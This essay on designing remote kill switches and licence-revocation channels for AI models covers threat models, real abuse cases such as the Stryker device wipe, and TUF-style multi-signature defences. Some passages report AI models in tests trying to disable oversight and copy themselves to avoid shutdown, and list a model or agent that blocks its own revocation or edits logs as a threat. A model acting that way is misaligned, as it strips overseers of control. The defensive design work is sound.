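*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, always fails closed. If an agent's machine can't reach the server that verifies it within a set period, the system blocks all the agent's actions outside its own program until contact returns. The paper accepts this even for medical monitoring and power grids, arguing that acting under outdated rules is more dangerous than not acting. For customers who need continuous service, it recommends backup servers in other locations.

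An agent that sends marketing emails can usually stop safely, but if one that monitors patients' heart rhythms stops, nurses who rely on its alarms could miss an emergency. Before a vendor makes such a system fail closed, the hospital should have a backup ready, such as a conventional monitor with fixed alarm limits.

Reducing a system's functions is better than stopping it if a sudden stop could hurt someone and the remaining functions can't do the harm that the revocation is meant to prevent. Microsoft's 2007 system was a sensible example. Computers that failed validation lost optional updates and some visual effects but could still download security updates. Windows Defender, the built-in security program, still scanned for every threat but removed only the severe ones.

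A grid system could similarly switch from controlling equipment to advising human operators, who would decide whether to carry out its recommendations. Before switching, it should finish or reverse any operation already under way, since stopping halfway could leave equipment in a dangerous state.

Advice is safe only if the model's judgement is sound. If the vendor revokes the system because its recommendations are wrong, the stop order should switch off the advice too. A copy that has merely lost contact can't check whether the vendor has found such a fault, so the vendor and the operator must agree in advance what it may still do.

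The degraded mode also needs a time limit. Otherwise, an operator who disconnected the system could keep getting its advice forever. The vendor might allow another 30 days, with a daily warning in the control room, before the system stops.

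## How attackers and insiders can abuse the off switch

The failures at Microsoft, O2 and Mozilla were accidents. Someone who takes control of a revocation channel can cause the same kind of outage on purpose, choose the worst day for it and obstruct the repair.

To protect the revocation channel, a vendor needs a *threat model*, which lists who might attack the channel, what they want and how they could get it. Most attacks have one of four goals.

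| Goal | Who might try | What they could attack | What might give them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a wrongful shutdown | A hostile state, an extortionist, a dismissed employee, a competitor | Administrators' accounts, the signing key, the server's connection, the staff who handle complaints | Copies stop with no matching decision in the vendor's records |
| Prevent a legitimate shutdown | The holder of the copy, a bribed employee, the model itself | The check in the copy, the list of revoked customers, the signing key | A revoked copy is still in use, or the list has changed for no recorded reason |
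| Get into the customer's machine | A hostile state, a criminal gang | The licensing program and its updates | The licensing program starts other programs or contacts unfamiliar addresses |
| Learn who uses the model and when | A competitor, a foreign intelligence service | Check-in records, network traffic | Someone copies the records in bulk (watching the traffic may leave no sign) |

A criminal can block stop orders by flooding the vendor's server with junk traffic, which helps anyone who wants to keep using a revoked copy. If the flood outlasts the leases, honest customers lose the program because they can't renew, while anyone who has removed the licence check can keep using it.

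An attacker can also cause a shutdown without breaking into anything. A competitor could send the vendor forged evidence that a hospital is misusing the image sorter, and the vendor's staff might then revoke the hospital's licence. The technical records would show a normal revocation by an authorised employee.

### The attack on Stryker

In March 2026 attackers reportedly used Stryker's own remote wipe against it. Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with 56,000 employees, managed its employees' computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, a device management service.

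*Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that intruders took over an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator account. They then used Intune to wipe nearly 80,000 devices, about seven a second, between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC on March 11, when it was the middle of the night at Stryker's Michigan headquarters.

These details come from one unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) had already reported the use of Intune, also citing an anonymous source. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded with an alert urging organisations to protect their device management systems against misuse. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert, which makes the anonymous accounts more credible.

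Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, according to news reports there. One employee told the Irish Examiner that the wipe had also hit personal phones with Microsoft Outlook on them. People who said they worked at Stryker wrote on Reddit that they had received urgent instructions to uninstall Intune.

Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility and said the attack was retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. It also claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries, although Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. The lower figure of nearly 80,000 devices is also uncertain, but Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

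Stryker first said it had found no malware. In the March 23 entry of its *Customer Updates* (2026), it corrected this and said the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, added that the disruption had affected parts of the company's network beyond its Microsoft systems.

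The attack interrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to order through sales representatives, and some patients waiting for personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. By April 9, four weeks after the attack, the company's manufacturing network was fully operational, according to MassDevice.

Stryker's medical devices kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal network. Stryker said its LIFENET system was working normally, but that some hospitals or their software suppliers might have stopped sending data through it. After an attack on an AI vendor, customers might likewise switch off working copies of its model because they no longer trust them.

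An AI vendor should keep its verification server separate from its office systems. If the same accounts control both, an intruder who steals one account can stop hospitals' copies of the model as well as erase staff laptops.

### Why the commands looked legitimate

Security software on a laptop looks for files and behaviour typical of malware. A wipe command from Intune is normal, because employers send one whenever someone loses a phone. If the reports are right, Stryker's devices received their commands from the genuine server, through an account with permission to send them, so nothing in any single command would have distinguished it from a legitimate one.

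WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident*, a notice for water utilities, warns that attackers continue to favour legitimate login details over methods that are easier to detect. Digital signatures don't stop these attackers, because the server will sign orders from an intruder using an administrator's account.

Abuse is easier to spot in the pattern of commands. Suppose an employer normally wipes 20 lost or retired devices a day. If a newly created account starts wiping seven a second, something is clearly wrong, but someone has to notice and be able to stop it. At the rate reported for Stryker, a ten-minute delay would allow more than 4,000 devices to be wiped.

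Suppose 500 hospitals run the image sorter on 72-hour leases with hourly check-ins, and an intruder takes over the vendor's administrator account. If the intruder makes the server refuse renewals, staff have almost three days to notice before the first copy stops. If the intruder instead issues false stop orders with valid signatures, every connected copy stops within an hour despite the long lease.

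The damage also depends on what the order does. If it only makes the program stop accepting images, the vendor can undo it by issuing 500 new leases. If it also deletes the weights from the hospitals' disks, the vendor may have to send them again. Sending 500 copies of an 800-gigabyte model through one ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost four days at full speed.

### A former employee in Texas

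An insider may know how the switch works and which colleagues can use it. In 2010 Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, used an internet service to pressure customers who fell behind on their payments. A device in each car let the dealership disable the starter or sound the horn.

In February a car dealership dismissed a 20-year-old employee. More than 100 customers later found their cars wouldn't start or their horns were blaring. On March 17 police arrested the former employee and accused him of using a former colleague's password to disable the cars and set off the horns remotely. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that customers missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks.

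According to Softpedia, the dealership had disabled the man's account when it dismissed him, but his colleague's still worked. The dealership at first blamed a system failure. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) says the problem ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. Police traced the suspect through the internet address behind the commands, which was recorded in server logs.

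Checking the list of disabled cars against payment records could have revealed the attack sooner, because customers who had paid on time should not have been on the list. An AI vendor can similarly check the copies of its model that have stopped against the approved revocations.

A co-owner of Pay Technologies, the company behind the system, said the horns had probably not sounded in the middle of the night, because the service blocks that function after a certain hour. A built-in limit like this restricts both the dealership's staff and an intruder with a stolen password.

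### Keeping a revoked copy running

The holder of a revoked copy can try to keep it running by disconnecting it, setting back its clock or removing its licence check. Someone at the vendor can keep it running without touching the copy. For example, a bribed employee could delete the customer from the list of revoked accounts, so that the server continues to issue valid leases.

A thief who copies the signing key can issue valid leases from any computer. Requests for those leases never reach the vendor's server, so its records look normal. The only evidence may be that a customer whose access the vendor revoked in May is still using the model to sort X-rays in July.

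Lawmakers also worry that a model might interfere with its own shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order a shutdown after certain incidents, including a model hiding its actions from a monitor, subverting a shutdown mechanism or obtaining its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. He didn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so his statement is evidence that such behaviour can occur but not of how likely it is.

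An AI agent with credentials might be able to abuse the off switch, unlike a model that can only label X-rays. If the vendor uses an agent to maintain its verification server, that agent has an insider's access. Staff should be suspicious if it edits logs or changes the licensing code when its task doesn't require doing so.

### A way into the customer's machine

Licensing software can also be a security risk for the customer. A shared licence server has to accept requests from other computers, and licensing programs often run with more privileges than the products they protect. Vendors may install the same program on thousands of customers' machines, so one flaw can expose them all.

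The German company Wibu-Systems makes CodeMeter, a licensing program that many suppliers of industrial software, including Siemens and Rockwell Automation, have built into their products. In September 2020 CISA published a warning about six flaws that researchers at the security company Claroty had found in CodeMeter. The most serious scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could forge licences, stop programs that relied on CodeMeter or possibly run other code on the machine.

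Attackers could thus use CodeMeter to pursue three of the four goals in the threat model. They might forge a licence to keep a revoked program running, crash CodeMeter to stop a factory's software, or run their own code to take over the computer. Wibu-Systems released fixes, but factories first had to find out which of their machines had CodeMeter, since it often came as part of another company's product.

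A flaw like this in an AI model's licensing program could expose whatever else is on the machine, such as the patients' scans on the hospital's server. An attacker who got in through the licence check might also be able to read the decrypted weights and steal the model the check was meant to protect.

Attackers and insiders can also abuse updates. If the licensing program installs any update with the vendor's signature, whoever controls the signing key can replace the program. The Pentagon had a similar worry when it argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged version of Claude.

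A licensing program's normal behaviour is predictable, which makes an intrusion easier to spot. The hospital's copy should exchange only a few short messages with one server. If it starts sending gigabytes of data or connects to an address it has never used before, the hospital should investigate.

### Learning who uses the model

The vendor learns from each check-in that a particular customer's copy was running at a particular time. The hospital's nightly check-in reveals little, but a copy that renews its lease every ten minutes produces 144 records a day. If an agent checks the kill switch before every action, the vendor can also see how much work the agent is doing.

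Suppose a defence ministry normally runs a model on 200 machines, and one weekend 2,000 machines request leases. A spy with access to the vendor's lease records could guess that the ministry was preparing an operation, without reading any prompts. A competitor could use the same records to identify the vendor's customers and approach those whose use was falling.

Encryption hides the contents of a check-in, but usually not its timing or destination. Someone watching the ministry's internet connection could see how often the ministry contacted the verification server. The vendor might never notice, whereas a thief who copied the vendor's records would probably leave traces in its access logs.

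Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by closing its status server, but an AI developer may not be free to discard its records. After a shutdown order, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's *telemetry*, the data the system collects about its own operation. Officials could use these records to check that the company had obeyed, but the records would also be valuable to a thief.

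### The switch as a vulnerability

Critics have argued for 25 years that remote off switches create the danger they are supposed to prevent. In 2000, American states were considering the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software contracts. Its "electronic self-help" provision would let a company remotely shut down software if the customer broke the contract.

SecurityFocus' *The Fine Print in UCITA* warned that software makers would install secret back doors so they could shut down customers' systems remotely. It quoted a letter to state lawmakers from Barbara Simons, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, and computer security expert Eugene Spafford. If a vendor could shut down a customer's system remotely, they wrote, "someone else may be able to do so as well". They were concerned about hospital control systems, fingerprint searches and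 factory assembly lines. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, a model state law on software licensing, and its drafters later banned electronic self-help, the practice of vendors remotely disabling software in a dispute.

The attacks in Texas and at Stryker support the warning, but no law required either switch. The dealership wanted to collect payments and Stryker needed to manage its employees' devices, so companies will have remote controls to secure whether or not a government requires them.

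The AI Kill Switch Act revived the argument in 2026. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe the kind of scenario they say inspired the bill, in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

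If the passwords a kill switch relied on were stolen, the switch would be useless, but people could still cut the power. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He considers shutting down AI on a global scale almost impossible.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a kill switch a back door and, like NVIDIA, compares it with the Clipper Chip. It accepts, however, that a kill switch threatens a service's availability rather than the secrecy of messages.

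The objection is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already switch them off. In June 2026, a month before the bill was introduced, an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it, or suspend an account. An intruder with enough access to a developer's systems could already do all three.

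The danger a law adds therefore depends partly on the switch's reach. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism and earn at least $500 million a year from it. CyberScoop warns that developers would have to build kill switches into infrastructure such as banks, power grids and water systems. But if those systems use a hosted model, they already depend on a service the developer can stop.

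The bill could come to cover more models, because the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available. If the department extended the rule to copies on customers' machines, developers might have to add licence checks where none existed. These checks would create a new way to stop those copies and possibly to break into the machines.

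A law can also increase the number of people who can use the switch. Under the bill, officials would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. An intruder in a government network could forge an order but would still have to persuade the company to obey it. The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million for each day the company disobeyed, so an employee who received a convincing forgery at 3 a.m. might be reluctant to wait for confirmation.

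*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments have their own kill switches, so that a regulator could stop several companies' systems at once when an emergency leaves no time to contact each company. An intruder who took over such a switch could also stop all those systems at once.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute to keep running. An attacker could stop every chip that relied on these messages by blocking them for little more than a minute, without having to forge any.

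The danger also grows if many companies use the same switch. The bill would have CISA publish voluntary standards, so each company could build its own controls, and an intruder would probably have to break into the companies one by one. But if most of them bought the same product, as many suppliers of industrial software did with CodeMeter, a single flaw could expose them all. A switch built in-house avoids that shared risk but may get less testing than a widely used product.

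## Building a revocation channel that no single server or key controls

One stolen login was reportedly enough to disable the cars in Texas, and another to wipe the devices at Stryker. A vendor can design its revocation channel so that no single password, server or signing key gives an intruder that much power.

| Step | Threat it answers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept only three commands: renew, restrict and stop | An intruder installs software through the channel | The vendor needs a separate system for updates |
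| 2. Put the version, target, expiry and a counter in every signed message | Someone reuses an old order or sends it to the wrong hospital | Each copy needs memory that its owner can't reset |
| 3. Give each job its own key | One stolen key controls everything | The vendor has more keys to store and replace |
| 4. Deliver messages through several servers that hold no keys | An attacker captures or floods a server | The vendor can't easily count the copies in use |
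| 5. Require several people to sign a major order | A thief or a bribed employee acts alone | An urgent order may come late |
| 6. Record every order where outsiders can see it | Someone hides a shutdown or a reprieve | The record may expose customers |
| 7. Spread large revocations over time | Every copy stops before anyone notices | A genuine revocation takes longer |
| 8. Rehearse restoring service | A wrongful shutdown lasts for days | Staff time and short planned interruptions |

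### Three commands and nothing else

The hospital's copy should accept only three commands through the revocation channel: renew the lease, restrict the program to certain functions, or stop. Someone who steals the keys can then stop the image sorter or keep it running, but can't make the hospital's server run new code. The program that reads the commands can also be short, which makes flaws like those in CodeMeter less likely.

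Updates need separate keys and servers from the revocation channel, with equally strong protection. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quotes a warning that a rogue programmer at a metering company could add code to switch off every meter on a chosen date a year later. With separate channels, the vendor can't push an urgent repair through the revocation channel.

### What a message must contain

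Suppose the vendor stops the image sorter at one hospital in May and restores it the next day. Anyone who recorded the stop order could send it again in June, or send it to another hospital, and the signature would still be valid. The signature therefore has to cover four details that the copy can check:

- **Model version.** The copy ignores an order for version 4.1 if the hospital has replaced it with 4.2.
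- **Target.** A copy at hospital 317 ignores an order for hospital 318.
- **Expiry.** The copy ignores an order that arrives too late.
- **Counter.** After accepting order 58, the copy ignores order 57 and everything before it.

The expiry time stops an attacker from holding back a genuine order and releasing it at a worse moment. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) analyses such attacks on electricity systems, including how someone could use them to change grid load.

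A stop order's expiry time should limit only when a copy may accept the order. If it also ended the stop, a revoked copy would start again when the order expired. The copy should stay off until a higher-numbered message restores it. If leases last 72 hours, a stop order needs to be valid for only 72 hours, because any copy that stays offline longer will have stopped when its lease ran out.

The counter works only if the copy stores the highest number it has accepted. If that number is in an ordinary file and the hospital's administrator restores the server from last week's backup, the file would revert to last week's number and the copy would lose its record of the stop order. The number therefore belongs in protected memory, like the licence numbers in Petrie's chip design.

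### The Update Framework

In August 2008 an intruder broke into a system that Red Hat, a maker of Linux software, used to sign its programs. The intruder used the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed the signing key was safe inside special hardware, but customers' computers accepted anything signed with that key, and Red Hat had no secure way to make them stop accepting it.

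Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, describe this case and propose a design that survives the theft of some keys. They treat the ability to get a file signed as equivalent to having the key. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), divides signing among four roles:

- *Root* signs a list of the keys that computers should trust for each role, and how many signatures each role needs.
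- *Targets* signs a list of the available files, with each file's size and digital fingerprint.
- *Snapshot* signs a list of the current version of each targets list, so that an attacker can't combine old lists with new ones.
- *Timestamp* signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot. An automatic process issues a new one often, and each one soon expires.

A computer looking for updates downloads the timestamp first. If the timestamp points to a new snapshot, the computer downloads that, then the targets list, and finally the file. It rejects any document that has too few signatures, has expired or is older than the one it already holds. It also stops downloading after a set number of bytes, so a malicious server can't overwhelm it with an endless file.

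Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief could do with each role's keys. A thief who has the timestamp key and can intercept a computer's connection can hide new updates from that computer, but only until one of the other documents expires. The targets keys are useless alone. To install malicious software, the thief needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, or enough root keys to authorize new keys for those roles.

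The root keys therefore need the best protection. Samuel and colleagues recommend keeping them offline and using them rarely, and consider it reasonable for a root document to last several years. They suggest requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles, even in small projects. A single key on a networked computer is enough for the timestamp role.

If a thief takes one root key, the other holders can sign a new root document without it. A computer accepts the new document only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it, and its version number is exactly one higher than that of the document the computer already has. A computer that has been off for a year must therefore check every version it missed, in order. If thieves have enough root keys to sign their own document, the framework can't repair the damage, and the vendor has to reach each customer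 some other way.

TUF does not help if authorized people sign something they shouldn't. Samuel and colleagues assumed that a software project's internal procedures were secure, so a vendor has to separately protect how it decides what to sign.

### Adapting the design to leases

A revocation channel can't use TUF unchanged. If an attacker blocks a software update, the old version keeps running, but if an attacker blocks a renewal for long enough, the program stops. A vendor could adapt the roles like this:

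1. Five people hold root keys offline. Three of them must sign any change to the list of trusted keys.
2. The same five people hold separate keys for a *revocation list*, which contains every revoked customer, machine and version. Three must sign it. Each list lasts 14 days, and they sign a new one every week even if nothing has changed.
3. Every hour, a signing machine issues a statement that identifies the latest revocation list. Each statement lasts 72 hours.
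4. The hospital's copy runs while it has a current statement and a current list that doesn't include it.

The hourly statement serves as the lease, so L is 72 hours and R is one hour. The vendor can leave out the snapshot role because there is only one list to track.

Every hospital receives the same statement, so the servers that deliver it don't need a signing key. The vendor can rent them from different companies in different countries. A captured server can withhold messages or repeat old ones, but it can't forge a new one. If the hospital's copy checks several servers and uses the newest valid statement, an attacker has to block all of them. The servers don't need to identify the hospital, so there are fewer records for a spy to steal. But without that information, the vendor can't count the copies in use or tie a lease to one machine.

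The signing machine should not answer any requests from the internet. It can send its statements to the delivery servers, as Samuel and colleagues recommended for TUF.

A thief who stole the key that signs statements identifying the current revocation list could sign new statements that identify an old list. This would keep a revoked copy running until the old list expired, up to 14 days later. Making lists expire sooner would reduce this risk but give the vendor less time to find three signers. If the key holders sign a new list every week and each list lasts 14 days, they can be a week late before any copy stops.

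The thief could also use the key to cause a mass shutdown. One captured server could deliver a forged statement with the highest counter the format allows. Copies that accept it will reject the vendor's genuine statements as old and stop when the forgery expires, 72 hours later. In TUF's terminology, this is a *fast-forward attack*. To recover, the root holders replace the stolen key, and each computer then clears its stored counter. Computers will still reject the old statements because they carry the old key's signature. The vendor has three days to complete the recovery, so it needs an alarm for statements it did not issue.

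A vendor can also require agreement from outside the company. *go-tuf*, a library for building TUF systems, can require several independent sources to list the same file. A hospital's copy could similarly ignore a global stop unless both the vendor and an outside body had published it. But either of them could then prevent a shutdown by refusing to publish the stop.

### Three signatures out of five

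Suppose each of the five holders has a 2 per cent chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that thieves get exactly three keys is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98². Adding the much smaller chances of four and five keys brings the total to about 0.008 per cent, or one in 13,000.

The vendor cannot get an urgent order signed if three or more holders are unreachable. If each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation, with 0.1 in place of 0.02, gives a chance of failure of about 0.9 per cent.

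| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the holders can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8% |

Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders is safer than relying on a single key, both when keys are stolen and when keyholders are absent. Requiring a fourth signature would make a successful theft about 100 times less likely, but about one urgent order in twelve would fail because too few keyholders were available.

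Samuel and colleagues preferred a list of separate signatures to cryptographic schemes that merge them into one. A list is easier to build correctly, and its only drawback is a longer message. The copy counts the valid signatures and must count each key only once, or a thief with one key could sign three times and be counted as three signers.

The holders also have to know what they are signing. If they all read the order on the vendor's website, an intruder who altered that page could get three honest holders to sign a false order. Each holder's signing device should therefore show the command and target on its own screen, and the holder should confirm the reason by phone. These checks might add half an hour to an urgent order.

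### When five keys amount to one

Suppose all five holders unlock their keys through the vendor's staff login system, and an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of taking over that system in a year. The chance of a forged order is then slightly more than 1 per cent, about 130 times the earlier figure. Requiring all five signatures would barely reduce that chance, because the intruder would get all five keys at once.

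The security company Mandiant demonstrated the danger in a test attack on an industrial utility. According to Battery Power Tips, the utility managed its office and industrial networks through one central administration system. Once Mandiant's testers controlled the office network, they could steal login details for the meter controls and order a smart meter to disconnect.

Holders can also share a weakness even if they have separate logins. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are no safer than a single key, and they recommend separate machines and different passwords. They also advise generating keys with different software, since a flaw in one program could make all its keys easy to guess. The 0.9 per cent figure is too low if holders are likely to be unavailable at the same time, for example because all five attend the same conference or use the same phone network.

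CISA's alert of March 18, 2026, a week after the attack on Stryker, recommends a simpler version of shared signing, in which a second administrative account must approve device wipes and other high-impact changes, including changes to administrators' permissions. CISA also recommends phishing-resistant logins and permissions that limit what administrators can do and which devices they can affect.

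Two-account approval would have stopped someone like the former employee in Texas, who allegedly had one colleague's password. It is weaker against an intruder who can create administrators, as the attackers at Stryker reportedly did, and who may therefore be able to create the approver too. In *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, McMurry (2026) calls the measure a "speed bump". McMurry writes for a security company with an interest in finding gaps, but *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane*, from the IT news site Petri, makes a similar point. It supports CISA's advice as a baseline but argues that a broader problem in the architecture remains.

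An AI vendor can avoid much of that problem by having the copy check the signatures. An intruder then gains nothing by creating a new administrator, because the copy trusts only the five keys on its root list. The holders should keep those keys on separate devices that don't use the company login.

### Many signatures for a global stop, few for one account

It is safer to match the number of signatures to the damage an order could do than to require three for every order. If staff had to wake three people to suspend one stolen account, they might start leaving their signing devices with a colleague.

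| Order | Signatures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one customer | 1, from the duty officer | At most five customers between weekly lists |
| Stop one version everywhere | 3 of 5 | Spread over several hours |
| Stop one version everywhere at once | 4 of 5 | None |
| Pause a revocation that has begun | 1 of 5 | Four hours, once per order |
| Change the keys or these limits | 4 of 5 | Takes effect after a day, except to replace a stolen key |

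Replacing a stolen key should require only three signatures, so that one more absent holder can't delay it. TUF already supports a limited power like the duty officer's, since its targets role can delegate part of its authority to another key and withdraw it later. Uptane, a variant of TUF for cars, also divides signing duties so that one stolen key doesn't necessarily endanger the whole system.

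Without a limit on how many customers the duty officer can stop, a thief with the officer's key could stop all 500 hospitals by signing a separate order for each. The copies of the model can prevent this because each one downloads the officer's whole list and rejects it if it contains more than five customers.

Restoring service should take as many signatures as stopping it did. Otherwise, an intruder with one key could put a revoked model back into use. A single key holder can safely pause an order, though, because the pause gives the others time to investigate and then ends automatically.

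### A record of every order

The thief could get around the limit of five by sending each hospital a different list. Each list would name only five customers, but 100 lists could cover all 500.

The vendor can expose this by entering every list in a public log that allows additions but no changes, and by programming the copies to reject any list without a receipt from the log. Anyone who checked the log could then see two lists with the same number. Web browsers rely on similar logs to catch certificates that an authority should not have issued. The log also makes it harder for a bribed employee to remove a customer from the revocation list unnoticed.

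A public log could embarrass a hospital or warn a suspect. The vendor can replace customers' names with random numbers and let only auditors see which number belongs to which customer. For a sensitive case, it can publish the order's digital fingerprint at once and the details months later. Anyone can then check the details against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the order since. If the log fails, the vendor can't issue new lists, so it needs a second log with a different operator.

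### Slowing a mass shutdown

Electricity companies have faced the same danger for longer. Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the company disconnect a home remotely, and disconnecting many homes at once could destabilise the grid. When Britain planned its meters, the government asked GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, to help design layers of security to prevent a mass disconnection, according to ITPro.

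*Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) assumed that an attacker had already sent malicious disconnection commands to electricity meters. It described meters that wait a random time before obeying, and tested them in several attack scenarios. The delays prevented rapid changes in the grid's total load and gave the utility time to detect and stop an attack. A *geometric delay* greatly reduced the size of the attack with little effect on the utility's daily work.

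With a geometric delay, a device makes a random draw at regular intervals and carries out the command when a draw succeeds. Suppose 500 hospitals receive a stop order together, and each hospital's copy of the program has a 5 per cent chance of stopping every ten minutes. If staff discover that the order is false and cancel it after half an hour, about 71 hospitals will have lost the program. If the order is genuine, the average copy runs for three hours and 20 minutes after receiving it, and about 12 copies are still running after 12 hours. Copies with a pending order should check for a cancellation every few minutes, or it will come too late.

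A utility can usually wait a few hours to disconnect a customer who has moved out, but grid operators often can't delay other commands that long. Mashima, Rajendran and colleagues studied delays that give a computer time to simulate a command's effects before equipment carries it out (*On Optimization of Command-Delaying for Advanced Command Authentication in Smart Grid Systems*, 2019). The simulation took up to nine seconds for a model of a large grid. They note that delaying every command could break timing rules and make the grid unstable.

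Mashima and colleagues solve this by delaying only some commands. Each command that disconnects a load gets an impact score *s*, such as the load's size, and a delay *k*, which is either zero or a fixed maximum. The operator looks for the delays that maximize the sum of *s* × *k* while keeping the grid stable in every emergency planned for. With 100 loads there are too many combinations to try, so they start by delaying every command, then remove delays, beginning with the loads that matter least, until the simulated grid is stable.

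An AI vendor can apply the same principle with less mathematics. It should delay the orders that would do the most damage if false, unless waiting could do more damage. In the table above, three signatures start a slow stop and a fourth removes the delay. If the fourth holder is unreachable, the slow stop can still begin.

A delay built into each copy also protects against someone who has captured the servers. It prevents a sudden change in electrical load too, which matters little for image sorters but could matter for AI chips. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a sudden change of hundreds of megawatts can severely affect a grid. A large AI data centre can use that much, so stopping all its chips in the same second could disrupt the grid. If the change takes several minutes,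 operators have time to adjust their generators. British rules require a random delay of up to ten minutes for car chargers.

### Caps on the number of orders

A vendor can also limit how many orders go out in a given period. In Britain, messages to smart meters pass through the Data Communications Company (DCC). According to the *Solution Design Document and Legal Text* from SECCo, the company that manages the rules for smart meters, the DCC must hold any messages above a set threshold in its central systems. SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* also allow energy companies to set a lower warning threshold, which triggers a notice without holding any messages back.

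When the DCC holds an energy company's messages, it tells the company by email. SECCo's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) raised the problem that the company might not see the email, leaving its genuine commands blocked. An AI vendor should phone someone instead.

Suppose the vendor caps revocations at 50 hospitals an hour. If staff catch an intruder after two hours, the intruder will have stopped the program at 100 hospitals, but a genuine revocation at all 500 will take ten hours. The vendor can use that time to start with five hospitals that have a backup ready and check that the program stops cleanly there before revoking it at the others.

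An intruder may try to raise the cap first. Smart DCC's *ECOS ADT User Guidelines* (2023) describe a sequence number in the files that set the thresholds, which prevents anyone from restoring an old limit by resending an old file. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest another check that doesn't depend on a fixed cap, in which a monitoring service compares the grid operator's request with the commands that companies then send to devices, and blocks commands that go well beyond the request. An AI vendor could similarly compare outgoing stop orders with the decision that authorised them.

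### Restoring service

A stopped copy has to keep checking in, or it will never receive the message that restores it. It also has to keep its weights, since sending them to every hospital again could take days.

The vendor should write the recovery procedure before it needs one. SECCo's *SMKI PMA Guidance on Recovery for SMETS1 Keys*, which covers compromised keys for Britain's first generation of smart meters, sets out what to do before, during and after recovery and includes a standard form for reporting the compromise. For the image sorter, the procedure might be:

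1. One holder pauses the false order, and staff find out which keys the intruder has.
2. Three root holders replace those keys.
3. Three holders sign a new revocation list without the wrongly stopped hospitals.
4. Connected copies restart at their next check-in. Couriers take the list to hospitals that can't connect.

The vendor can practise this every few months on its own machines and once a year at a hospital that agrees to a short interruption. A rehearsal may show that a holder has forgotten a password or that a spare key no longer works.

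### An override for the customer

Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe systems that adjust heat pumps and car chargers remotely but can let the household override them. A hospital might want the same right over its image-sorting model. If attackers or a broken server stopped the model, two senior staff could switch it back on for 24 hours without waiting for the vendor.

The same override would also help a customer escape a legitimate revocation. With it, a disconnected copy with a 72-hour lease could run for 96 hours. The extra day is acceptable for the vendor in the earlier example, who could tolerate a week, but it would not be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

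The override should work once per incident, and the copy should report that it was used as soon as it reconnects. The stop order should also include a reason, because doctors may sensibly override an order about an unpaid bill, but not one that warns of missed fractures. For a dangerous fault, the key holders could mark the order so that no override works. Marking an order this way should require four signatures. Otherwise, an intruder with three stolen keys could block the override, which is the hospital's last protection.

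### Tests an auditor could run

An audit has to cover the people who can change the code as well as the code itself. *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022), by the security company X41 D-Sec, found TUF very mature but recommended further work on supply-chain attacks. It gives the example of an intruder taking over the project's online code repository, which the team trusted completely.

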